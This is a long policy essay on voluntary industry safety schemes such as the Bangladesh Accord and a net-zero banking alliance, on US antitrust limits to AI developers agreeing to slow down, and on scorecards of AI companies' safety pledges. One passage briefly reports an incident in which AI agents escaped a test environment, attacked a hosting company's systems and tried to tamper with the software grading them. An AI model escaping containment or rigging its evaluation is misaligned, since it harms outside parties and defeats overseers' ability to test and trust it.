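On 24 April 2013, the Rana Plaza building in Dhaka, Bangladesh, collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people and injuring over 3,000. Many of the victims made clothes for foreign brands. Three weeks later, brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, according to the legal study *The Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations*. Covington (2018), the law firm that represented the unions, reports that about 200 brands and retailers from more than 20 countries eventually joined and that the agreement covered over 1,600 suppliers.

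The brands paid for the scheme but shared control of it with unions, which had an equal number of seats on its steering committee. A representative of the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency, chaired the committee. The scheme employed its own inspectors and published their findings. Each brand promised to make its suppliers complete, by set deadlines, the repairs that inspectors ordered. It also promised to agree prices or other terms that made the repairs affordable. Without this second promise, a brand could have demanded both expensive repairs and lower prices, leaving the factory owner to pay for work that protected the brand's reputation.

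The unions could take a brand to arbitration. In 2016, two international federations, IndustriALL and UNI, brought cases against two fashion brands before a tribunal administered by the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. IndustriALL's *Settlement reached with global fashion brand in Bangladesh Accord arbitration* says the cases concerned whether the brands had required their suppliers to make repairs on time and had negotiated terms that let the suppliers pay for them. The tribunal confirmed that the commitments were binding, as the law firm Freshfields reports in *Update on Bangladesh Accord and landmark arbitration rulings*. Both brands settled before the tribunal decided whether they had broken their commitments.

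The brands paid more than $2.3 million towards repairs and had met all the terms of their settlements by July 2018, according to IndustriALL (2018). *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (Permanent Court of Arbitration, 2018) records that the tribunal formally closed both cases that month. The payment was small for a global fashion brand, but IPSO has never collected a fine. The outcome also fits Leveson's remark that contract disputes usually end in a payment. Here the money went into making factories safer, so it helped fulfil the brands' original promise.

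Arbitration was slow, and the cases took about two years of a five-year agreement. The brands' names stayed confidential, so shoppers could not avoid them and other companies learned only that some unnamed rival had paid. Two cases among 200 brands may mean that most brands complied, or that the unions could not afford to pursue more. Still, Leveson had asked who would want to enforce a contract between rival newspapers, and in Bangladesh the unions did. They represented people who worked in the buildings, and they had no reason to fear that a brand would sue them in return.

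Walmart, Gap and other mainly North American companies instead founded the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety in July 2013, a five-year programme that also inspected factories and pressed for repairs. Unions were not parties to it and could not take a member to arbitration. Companies chose which group to join, so selection bias would affect any attempt to measure what union enforcement added by comparing the two groups' factories. Some factories also supplied both groups, so both may have contributed to a repair.

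A binding contract committed a brand only for its term. The Alliance closed when its five years ended in 2018. The Bangladesh Accord's signatories replaced it with a new agreement, but each brand had to decide again whether to sign, and unions were soon urging more of them to do so, according to Freshfields. In 2021 brands signed a further agreement, which extended the approach beyond Bangladesh. The risk Leveson identified, that members would decline to renew, therefore existed in Bangladesh too, but there someone was prepared to enforce the contract while it lasted.

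### Banks and net zero

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance had many more members than INPO but much less power over them. Banks founded it in April 2021 under the UN Environment Programme's Finance Initiative. They pledged to cut the emissions associated with their loans and investments and to help the world economy reach net-zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050. Nearly 150 banks belonged at its peak, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). Each bank set its own targets within shared guidelines and reported on its own progress, an arrangement similar to the one AI developers accepted in Seoul.

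Members began leaving after Donald Trump won the US presidential election in November 2024. Goldman Sachs left in December, and the other five of the six largest American banks followed within about a month. Some US lawmakers had alleged that membership broke antitrust law (Insurance Journal, 2025). Banks in Canada and elsewhere then left too (ESG Dive, 2025).

In April 2025 the alliance issued new guidance that gave its members more flexibility, as Argus Media's *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative* (2025) describes. Banks no longer had to align their lending with the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C. HSBC and Barclays, two of Britain's biggest banks, still left that summer, which suggests that the cost of meeting the targets was not the main problem. A bank under political attack for belonging to a climate alliance gains little from easier targets, because it is still a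 member.

On 27 August 2025 the alliance's steering group asked the remaining members to vote on replacing membership with guidance that any bank could use. UNEP FI (2025), the UN initiative that hosted the alliance, presented this as the best way to continue supporting banks. The members agreed, and the alliance ceased operations on 3 October. A similar group for investment managers had suspended its activities earlier that year, shortly after BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, left it.

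The alliance therefore lost members, weakened its terms and closed within about a year. It had no insurer that required membership and no contract that bound banks for several years. Five-year contracts might have slowed the departures, but the banks probably would not have signed them while expecting antitrust allegations. The closure is weaker evidence about what the banks financed, because a bank can leave an alliance and keep its climate targets, or stay and miss them.

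The banks' scheme may have collapsed so much faster because powerful critics objected to membership itself. IPSO's critics want it to be stricter, and a newspaper can answer some of them by staying a member. The signatories of the White House's 2023 AI pledge faced no such pressure to leave, and none withdrew.

### Famous successes and failures

These cases are not a fair sample of voluntary schemes. Scholars and official inquiries study INPO because it seems to have worked unusually well, and the PCC because it failed in a public scandal. Suppose 100 industries adopt codes without penalties, and five end in scandal. Inquiries will produce long reports on those five and hardly anyone will write about the other 95, so people who rely on case histories will think such codes fail more often than they do. Case histories may also make strict schemes look more successful than they are, since a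 strict scheme that collapsed before it had many members would leave little to study.

The National Commission describes two lesser-known failures. In 2004, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began a voluntary programme that left large investment banks to assess their own risks. The SEC's chairman ended it four years later, calling it "fundamentally flawed", after banks such as Bear Stearns had misjudged the danger of falling house prices. In the other case, political opposition blocked regulation of toxic coal ash, and American power companies followed a voluntary storage plan instead. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the ash. These cases don't make the list of failures more representative, because they too became known through disasters.

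The cases also differ in too many ways to show which feature mattered. INPO has expert inspectors, an insurer that reads their reports, and a government regulator. Its members also share a reputation and had little reason to hide their technology from one another. IPSO has almost none of these features. If INPO worked, any one of them might explain why, or it might have taken the combination.

Changes within one industry are more informative than comparisons between industries, because more stays the same. British publishers moved from a scheme they could leave at will to five-year contracts with fines, but kept industry funding and a code written mostly by editors. After more than a decade, IPSO had issued no fines. This is fairly good evidence that a contract does little by itself when the firms it binds also fund the body that enforces it. A single case can also disprove a general claim.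 The Bangladesh settlements show that companies can sign a voluntary agreement and later have to pay under it, and the banks' departures show that having nearly 150 members does not guarantee that a scheme will last.

The timing of the schemes is another reason for caution in applying them to AI. Nuclear operators founded INPO after a meltdown, and brands signed the Bangladesh Accord just after rescuers finished searching the rubble of Rana Plaza. In both cases the companies had seen how failure could hurt them. A crisis is evidently not enough, since a scandal didn't make the newspapers accept strong enforcement. But both of the stricter schemes followed a disaster, and frontier AI developers have signed their pledges before any accident of that kind.

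## Law: what rivals may agree and when a promise can be enforced

The unions in Bangladesh could make clothing brands pay for factory repairs because the brands had signed a contract. AI companies have also signed their pledges, but a signature alone does not make those pledges enforceable.

### Why a pledge is usually not a contract

American courts enforce a promise as a contract only if its terms are definite enough to apply. Companies that signed the 2023 White House pledge committed to red-teaming, but the pledge doesn't specify how long the tests must last or what result would require a company to withhold a model. A company could have two employees test a model for one afternoon and claim it had complied, and a judge would find little basis in the text for rejecting that claim.

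The company must also have made its promise in exchange for something, which lawyers call consideration. In 2023 the White House gave the companies publicity but took on no obligation towards them. Rivals' promises to one another can count as consideration, since "I will test if you will" gives each side something of value. But no company's promise in the 2023 text or the Seoul text is made in exchange for another's.

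Courts sometimes enforce a promise even if nothing was given in return, when someone reasonably relied on it and lost by doing so. A hospital that bought an AI system because the developer had promised to run a particular test might have such a claim. Most people would not, because they could not point to anything they did in reliance on a pledge.

Even when there is a contract, an outsider can normally sue on it only if the parties meant to give outsiders that right. IPSO's contracts with publishers, for example, give readers no such right. A person who can sue still has to show a loss, which is hard if a company skips a safety test and nothing goes wrong.

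Better drafting could solve all of these problems. Suppose five developers promise one another not to release any new model until a named laboratory has run a named set of tests. A developer that releases a model early must pay $50 million into a research fund, and a consumer group may take that developer to arbitration. These promises would be definite and mutual, and the consumer group would have the right and the motive to enforce them. The developers would have to defend the $50 million as a reasonable estimate of the harm, because American courts refuse to enforce payments meant purely as punishment.

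But five competitors would then have agreed in writing on when they may sell their products. Competition law may forbid that, and courts do not enforce illegal contracts.

### How American competition law judges agreements between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost every commercial contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. They also require an agreement between separate firms, so a developer that decides alone to delay a model does not violate Section 1.

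Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, as illegal per se, which means they condemn them without considering any justification. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff first has to show that the agreement harms competition. The defendants can answer that it also helps competition, but the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit. For example, a court would condemn an agreement among all the bakers in a town to bake 20% fewer loaves, whatever their reasons, but it would probably weigh the effects of an agreement on a hygiene standard for ovens.

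An agreement among AI companies to slow development resembles an agreement among competitors to restrict output. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) describes a coordinated pause as, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat limits on product quality or the pace of improvement, not just on the number of units sold, as restrictions of output. It adds that a safety justification would probably not save an agreement whose only purpose was to restrict production.

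Safety may not be a good defence even under the rule of reason. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, a professional association that forbade engineers to bid against each other on price argued that price competition would lead to bad engineering and endanger the public. The court rejected this argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and an industry could not defend itself by arguing that competition was harmful. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to AI developers, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had never bought anything from them. But the engineers could have made much the same argument, because unsafe bridges endanger drivers who never hired an engineer.

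A 1984 case about televised college football is a little more favorable to the developers. The Supreme Court said that limits on output are ordinarily illegal per se, but it applied the rule of reason because a sports league cannot exist unless rival teams agree on some rules. It still struck down the limit on televised games. AI developers would find it harder to argue that their product needs an agreement among rivals, since they have sold it for years without one.

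### The September proposal to slow down together

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei argued that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His two reasons were that AI had begun to speed up AI research and that OpenAI had had an accident that July. According to Holland & Knight, about 1,200 AI agents escaped from a test environment, and hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the software grading them.

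The first step of Amodei's plan, embedded evaluators, requires no agreement between rivals, but the second would have companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Holland & Knight says they might limit computing power, the structure of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei said that laws could take too long and that companies should start working together voluntarily in the meantime. He also admitted that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging", and asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering certain safety conversations.

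His rivals replied the same day. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Sam Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the essay the right path forward. Altman later said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation before starting work.

On 18 September, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's company, formerly xAI) in a federal court in northern California. They hope to represent all paying subscribers to the four companies' chatbots. The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, makes a single claim under Section 1 and asks for an injunction and triple damages, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026).

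### The arguments in Buist v. Anthropic

The plaintiffs say the companies made their deal in public, with Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' posts as the acceptance, whereas most cartel plaintiffs have to find evidence of a secret deal. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, without any internal documents or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as evidence of intent.

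The complaint also alleges that private contacts came first. In July, senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement that each company faced strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone. According to the complaint, a working group of company representatives has met regularly since then. On 15 September, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

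The plaintiffs object to rivals deciding together to slow down, which they call a "shortcut" around individual responsibility (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They accept that any one company may choose to slow down, and they do not claim that the safety worries are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI could kill everyone if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety.

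The companies' best defence is probably that they have not agreed to anything specific, since nobody named a speed, a date or a limit on computing power. In a 2007 case about telephone companies, the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs must allege facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, and that similar behaviour by rivals is not enough. Musk also said that research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. His first point helps the defendants, but his second helps the plaintiffs, because subscribers pay for the capabilities that companies release.

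Altman's remark about an exemption is also more innocent in context. Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* quotes him as welcoming consistent federal safety requirements and saying that OpenAI could start "providing this confidence" without an exemption. He may have meant only that companies can work together on safety standards, which is much easier to defend than jointly limiting their speed. The July statement may also be protected because it was a request for the government to support a global slowdown, and American law generally lets competitors lobby together, even for measures that would reduce competition.

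A pledge too vague to enforce as a contract may still expose the companies to antitrust liability. The Supreme Court has described the test for an agreement as a "conscious commitment to a common scheme", which rivals can show through their conduct without settling detailed terms. The working group's discussions may matter more than the posts, since minutes showing a shared limit on training would fill the largest gap in the complaint.

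The plaintiffs also have to show that the agreement hurt them. They say that subscribers pay for steady improvements, so slower improvement at the same price amounts to an overcharge. But Levine reports that they concede in their complaint that the agreement has not yet affected the products, because development takes months. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had sped up doesn't help them either. But they could reply that progress would have been faster still without the agreement, and a threat of future harm can be enough for an injunction.

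The court has not yet ruled on these arguments. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoked arbitration, and the plaintiffs opposed both moves in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on 16 November, in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, that the judge had refused to separate SpaceXAI. That ruling did not decide whether the companies had an agreement. The first case conference is due on 23 December.

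The risk of damages can discourage cooperation even when the case against it is weak. Suppose a jury found that a slowdown had made a $20 monthly subscription worth $1 less a month to 10 million people for a year. The damages would be $120 million, which the law triples to $360 million. The plaintiffs could collect all of it from one defendant, which could not make the others pay their share. A company's lawyers may therefore advise it to stay out of a pacing agreement even if they think it could successfully defend the agreement in court.

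### Coordination with less legal risk

The legal risk depends on how the agreement works. Under a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then pause work on similar models until someone has found a way to deal with the danger. Felstead compares versions of this scheme and finds that the antitrust risk is small if each company decides for itself under public pressure, but that a court may hold a formal agreement to pause together illegal per se.

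In an intermediate version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and orders the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. He points out that notification, verification and penalties for cheating would make a pause more effective but would also help a plaintiff prove an agreement. Competition law therefore pushes rivals towards the pledges they have the least reason to keep, those where cheating is detected slowly and punished weakly.

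The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers some protection by requiring courts to judge joint ventures for research, production and certain kinds of standard-setting under the rule of reason. Companies that notify the government of the venture in time also face only actual damages if they lose, instead of triple damages. In the example above, that would reduce the damages from $360 million to $120 million.

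The act would suit a joint laboratory that studied how to detect dangerous behaviour in AI models, but not most pacing agreements, because it generally excludes agreements that restrict what members research outside the venture. Holland & Knight makes a similar distinction between companies that jointly invest in safety research while each sets its own timetable and companies that agree to slow down together. A shared safety test falls somewhere between the two. Developers can defend it as a standard if it happens to delay a dangerous model, but a test designed to delay every model would look more like a limit on output.

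Amodei's waiver would help only if the right body granted it. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can promise not to prosecute, but customers and state attorneys general could still sue. White House approval isn't enough either. In a 1940 case, oil companies argued that federal officials had known of and encouraged their scheme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court said this gave them no immunity, because Congress had not authorised the scheme.

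The Defense Production Act lets the government approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and a company that follows one has a defence against antitrust claims. The government used the Act in 2020 to let suppliers of medical equipment coordinate during the pandemic. Felstead would prefer a statute that requires developers to stop when a model reaches a specified level of danger, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy, but he thinks Congress is unlikely to pass one soon.

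New guidelines from the agencies would be a smaller step. Lawfare published a proposal for the Department of Justice and the FTC to state that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. The two agencies have since opened a public inquiry into collaboration between competitors, and several commenters have asked for protection for AI safety work.

### How promises gain legal force later

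A company that makes a promise on its own avoids the antitrust problem, and the promise may later be enforceable under other laws. The table shows who can use those laws and what a company risks.

| Law | Who can act | What a company risks |
|---|---|---|
| **Federal Trade Commission Act** | The FTC | Usually an order for a first deception, then fines for breaking the order |
| **California consumer law** | Customers and others who have lost money or property | Payments to customers or a court order, depending on the claim |
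| **California's SB 53** | The state attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| **EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice** | The European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The FTC can act against a company that misleads reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. If Amodei is right that safety attracts customers, a false safety promise should meet that test. Penalties can come late. Facebook accepted an FTC order in 2012 over broken privacy promises and paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking the order.

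In 2026 the FTC opened an investigation into possible unfair or deceptive practices at several leading AI companies (Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). CBS News reported that the agency was seeking documents on safety incidents and safeguards (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). The FTC also enforces competition law, so it could pursue companies for breaking their safety promises or for working with rivals to keep them. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has warned companies against using safety to lobby for rules that would keep out competitors.

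Customers have had some success suing over more ordinary promises. In November 2026 a federal judge in California let subscribers pursue claims that Anthropic had misled them by advertising "5x or 20x more usage", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Must Face Lawsuit Over Claude Subscription Marketing*. The session limits were 5 or 20 times higher, but the weekly limits were not. The judge also allowed a claim for breach of contract. Few safety pledges are as easy to enforce, because these customers had paid for a product advertised with a specific number.

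In a much more ambitious use of California law, four nonprofit groups asked a state court on 12 November to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI from developing or releasing new models, Boston 25 News reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. They accuse the companies of unfair competition through unsafe products, and cite the companies' own warnings that AI could destroy humanity. The plaintiffs in *Buist* use some of the same executives' warnings as evidence of an illegal slowdown. Executives who read both complaints may decide to say less about the risks, which would leave outsiders with fewer promises to check.

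### California's SB 53

Since January 2026, SB 53 has made large developers' safety frameworks legally binding. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework and comply with it, and may not materially change it without publishing the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance, except those that are reasonable and made in good faith.

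Under SB 53, the company still writes its own framework. As under the Seoul commitments, it can raise a danger threshold if it publishes its reasons, even if the state finds them unconvincing. The law therefore mainly constrains a company that breaks its framework without changing it. Employees may be the first to notice this, and SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers or violations, but it gives campaigners no right to sue.

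An early dispute showed how much can depend on a framework's wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI said it had complied and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. A developer that fears such accusations may find it easier to make its framework vaguer than to make it clearer.

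### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a recognised, voluntary way to show that they meet the binding requirements of the AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, so it must show compliance another way. A signatory that leaves the code gains little because the act still applies to it, just as a nuclear operator that left INPO would still have to satisfy its insurer.

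The code also gives developers less freedom over their own frameworks than SB 53 does. Signatories with the most capable models must give the framework to the Commission's AI Office and record how and why they change it. They must also bring in independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions. The Commission can demand information, test a model itself and, if necessary, restrict the model's sale in the EU.

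The Commission could not fine developers under these rules until 2 August 2026, so four months of enforcement are little evidence of how strict it will be. The possible fines are large enough to affect a company's decisions. A developer with worldwide sales of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, compared with at most $1 million for a single violation of SB 53. The fine would be for breaching the act rather than the code, but the Commission must take a developer's commitments under the code into account when it sets the amount.

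## Scoring AI companies against what they signed

The European Commission can demand information from a developer and fine it, but no official has the job of checking whether companies keep the 2023 White House pledge or the Seoul commitments. Outside researchers have tried to check this by comparing what the companies promised with what they publish about themselves. The companies did not choose these researchers or give them internal access, so the researchers are more independent than METR is at Anthropic but see much less.

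### Thirty yes-or-no questions

Wang and colleagues scored all 16 signatories of the White House pledge. The pledge doesn't specify what would count as keeping it, so they turned its eight commitments into 30 narrower yes-or-no questions, taken from the pledge's own wording. Two of the researchers separately answered every question for every company and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, or 76%. The whole team discussed the rest until it agreed.

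The researchers counted only what each company had itself published by 31 December 2024. For questions about a particular model, they used the company's flagship model on that date. Press reports and leaks did not affect the scores.

On average, the companies earned 53% of the points. OpenAI came first with 25 of 30 points (83%), just ahead of Anthropic with 80%. Apple came last with four points (13%), but it had signed only five months before the cut-off, while the others had all signed at least 15 months before it. The table shows how the companies did on each commitment.

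| Commitment | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Sharing information with companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 23% (17% in the abstract) |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Labelling AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Using AI for society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

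The 92% average for labelling is inflated because companies whose models produced no audio or images had nothing to label and got full marks. Anthropic received four of its 24 points this way. Among the eight companies that made such models, the average was 84%, which is still the best result for any commitment.

Public reporting counts for more than three times as much as rewarding outsiders because the pledge lists more things to report. All 16 companies reported one of these, their models' capabilities, which is expected since they have products to sell. If each commitment counted equally, the overall average would drop to 49%, with OpenAI still first and Apple still last.

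### Scoring the protection of model weights

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The pledge calls for companies to keep weights in a secure environment, run a programme to detect insider threats, and give access only to staff who need it for their jobs. Each measure is worth one point.

| | Secure environment | Insider threat programme | Limited access | Score |
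|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | Yes: describes secure research environments that protect weights | No evidence | Yes: describes a service that controls access to weights | 2 of 3 |
| **Amazon** | Yes: describes its security practices for weights | No evidence for its Nova models | No evidence | 1 of 3 |
| **Adobe** | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | 0 of 3 |

Small differences in wording could decide a point. Anthropic described tools for managing access in its policy but didn't specifically say that they restricted access to model weights, so it missed the third point. Nvidia provides related security services to its clients but scored zero because it had not clearly disclosed that it used the same protections itself.

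The paper gives two different averages for the commitment to protect model weights. The abstract reports 17%, with 11 companies at zero, including Palantir. The full table of scores gives Palantir all three points, which raises the average to 23% and leaves 10 companies at zero. The table is more likely to be right, because the overall average matches the reported 53.3% only if Palantir's three points count. Companies scored worst on this commitment in either case.

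### What a zero means

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company had kept that part of its promise, though it may have done so privately. Only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and a detailed account of security measures could help a thief. But for each of the three security points, at least one company had published enough to earn it. Wang and colleagues therefore think the other companies could disclose more without becoming less secure.

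Some zeros reflect a strict reading of the evidence. Adobe described attacking its image generator, Firefly, in internal tests, but got no point for internal red-teaming because it was unclear which risks the tests covered. Salesforce claimed credit for its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, but got no point because it hadn't specified that the bounty covered its AI systems.

The researchers gave credit for any constructive step, whatever else the company did, so a point doesn't prove good conduct. All 16 companies got the point for joining a forum on AI safety because they belonged to a consortium set up by a US government agency. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. With a method like this, a company could raise its score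 considerably just by publishing more about what it already does.

### Did the pledge change what companies did?

The study can't answer this, because it has no scores for companies that didn't sign and none from before July 2023. It also credits some conduct that is older than the pledge. Two of Meta's points rest on documents from 2022, one about a climate research partnership with Carnegie Mellon University and the other about a deep learning course that Meta built with Georgia Tech.

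Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Membership could earn a company two points, because the forum is a channel for sharing information about risks, but those points account for only about 7 of the 34 percentage points between the groups. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the September signatories. This is mostly the same finding, since all six forum members signed in July. Inflection, the only other July signatory, scored 37%, which is below the September average. Signing early therefore seems to matter less than being one of the large developers.

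Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the pledge better. That would be the same selection bias seen in Responsible Care. They recommend that companies report, perhaps six months after signing, what they have done about each commitment and whether they have changed anything because of it.

### The Seoul deadline

One promise in the Seoul commitments is much easier to check. The signatories agreed in May 2024 to publish their safety frameworks by the next AI summit, which France hosted in February 2025. The commitments also repeated most of the White House list, from red-teaming to labelling AI-generated content, and extended it to companies that had not signed the American pledge, such as Mistral of France, Samsung of South Korea and Zhipu of China. Four more companies joined later, making 20 in all.

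Shortly after the deadline, METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, showed 11 published frameworks, including a draft from xAI. By December 2025 the list had grown to 12 with the addition of Nvidia's. Six signatories had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) likewise concludes that eight of the 20 signatories had failed to honour the commitment, including all three Chinese ones.

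The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a more recent check, but it covers only seven of the 20 signatories. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published it in July. Five of the seven companies had published frameworks by early June, almost 16 months after the deadline, but Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) had not. The index leaves out the other six latecomers, so METR's figure of 12 remains the best count for the whole group.

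Missing the deadline had little consequence for these companies. The Seoul text sets no penalty and names no body to monitor the signatories. The UK and Republic of Korea governments have updated the official page only once since the announcement, in February 2025, to add new signatories. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, graded each company's response and announced that companies had fallen short, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*. By December, the bad publicity had affected at most one company, Nvidia. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments when the companies made them but expected that they would also need regulation, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

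A company without a framework may still hold back a dangerous model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Z.ai announced a two-week delay in releasing the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Z.ai used the time to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. The Seoul text was meant to produce roughly this conduct, though two months earlier Z.ai had still not published the framework it requires. It is harder to predict whether Z.ai would delay its next model, because the company hasn't said what level of danger would make it wait.

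### What the published frameworks commit companies to

The UK government's Seoul announcement highlighted the promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks a company could not sufficiently reduce, so one would expect every framework to explain when the company would stop. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists the contents of the 12 frameworks. Nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine give conditions for halting deployment and eight give conditions for halting development. Only six, those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, contain all three elements. By this count, fewer than a third of the 20 signatories had published the core of what they promised, and METR recorded only whether each element was present.

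In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined the same 12 documents in much more detail. The team, from SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

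To score well, a company has to state how much risk it will accept and tie a measure of a model's danger to a measure of its safeguards. For example, it might promise not to release a model that makes novices 10% more likely to complete a certain laboratory task until its safeguards block 99% of requests for that kind of help. Anyone who saw the test results could tell whether the company had kept the promise. The actual frameworks tend to use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without defining them. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

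Many of the frameworks also state only that a company "may consider" a step such as pausing development, and it is often unclear who would make the final decision. Several measure a model's risk against that of competitors' models. If every company did this, all their models could become more dangerous together without any company exceeding its own limit.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so the typical company could improve a great deal without inventing new practices. The gap was largest in governance, where the best practices together would score 75% and the median company scored 20%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described in any detail an executive responsible for risk. Banks and nuclear operators have had these arrangements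 for decades, so it is hard to blame their absence on the immaturity of AI safety research.

Companies could object that the standard is too demanding for such a young industry, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural at this stage. SaferAI is also marking companies against its own idea of a good framework, since its own Siméon Campos led the work that produced the criteria. But it published quotations and reasons for all 780 scores, so companies can dispute each one. A more basic limit is that the scores only assess documents, so a company could score 54% by copying all the best clauses and then ignore them.

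### The 2026 AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute does a broader assessment. For the July 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 headings, from tests for dangerous capabilities to whistleblower protections. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew best, and were free to decide how much weight to give each piece of evidence.

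Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The weakest area was preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities, where no company scored above a D+. Four companies' overall grades had dropped since the previous edition in December 2025, and only Meta's had risen. Some of these shifts may be due to changes in the test, because the institute had added headings on safety incidents and military use and brought in a new expert.

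Companies that signed the Seoul commitments did not consistently score higher than those that didn't. Signatories took the top five places, but also came seventh and last. The two that never signed, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, came sixth and eighth. Z.ai, which had no framework, finished above seventh-placed xAI, which had published one. The institute found no procedure in xAI's framework that connected a breach of its thresholds to a decision about release.

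The institute's own views about AI affect the grades. One heading covers whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, and another covers whether it answered the institute's survey, as five of the nine companies did. An executive who thinks the danger is exaggerated could fairly complain that the index penalizes disagreement, though these are only two of the 37 headings.

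### Where the scores agree and disagree

| | Wang and colleagues | Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What they scored** | Public evidence that companies kept the 2023 pledge | The text of safety frameworks | Safety practices in general |
| **Number of companies** | 16 | 12 | 9 |
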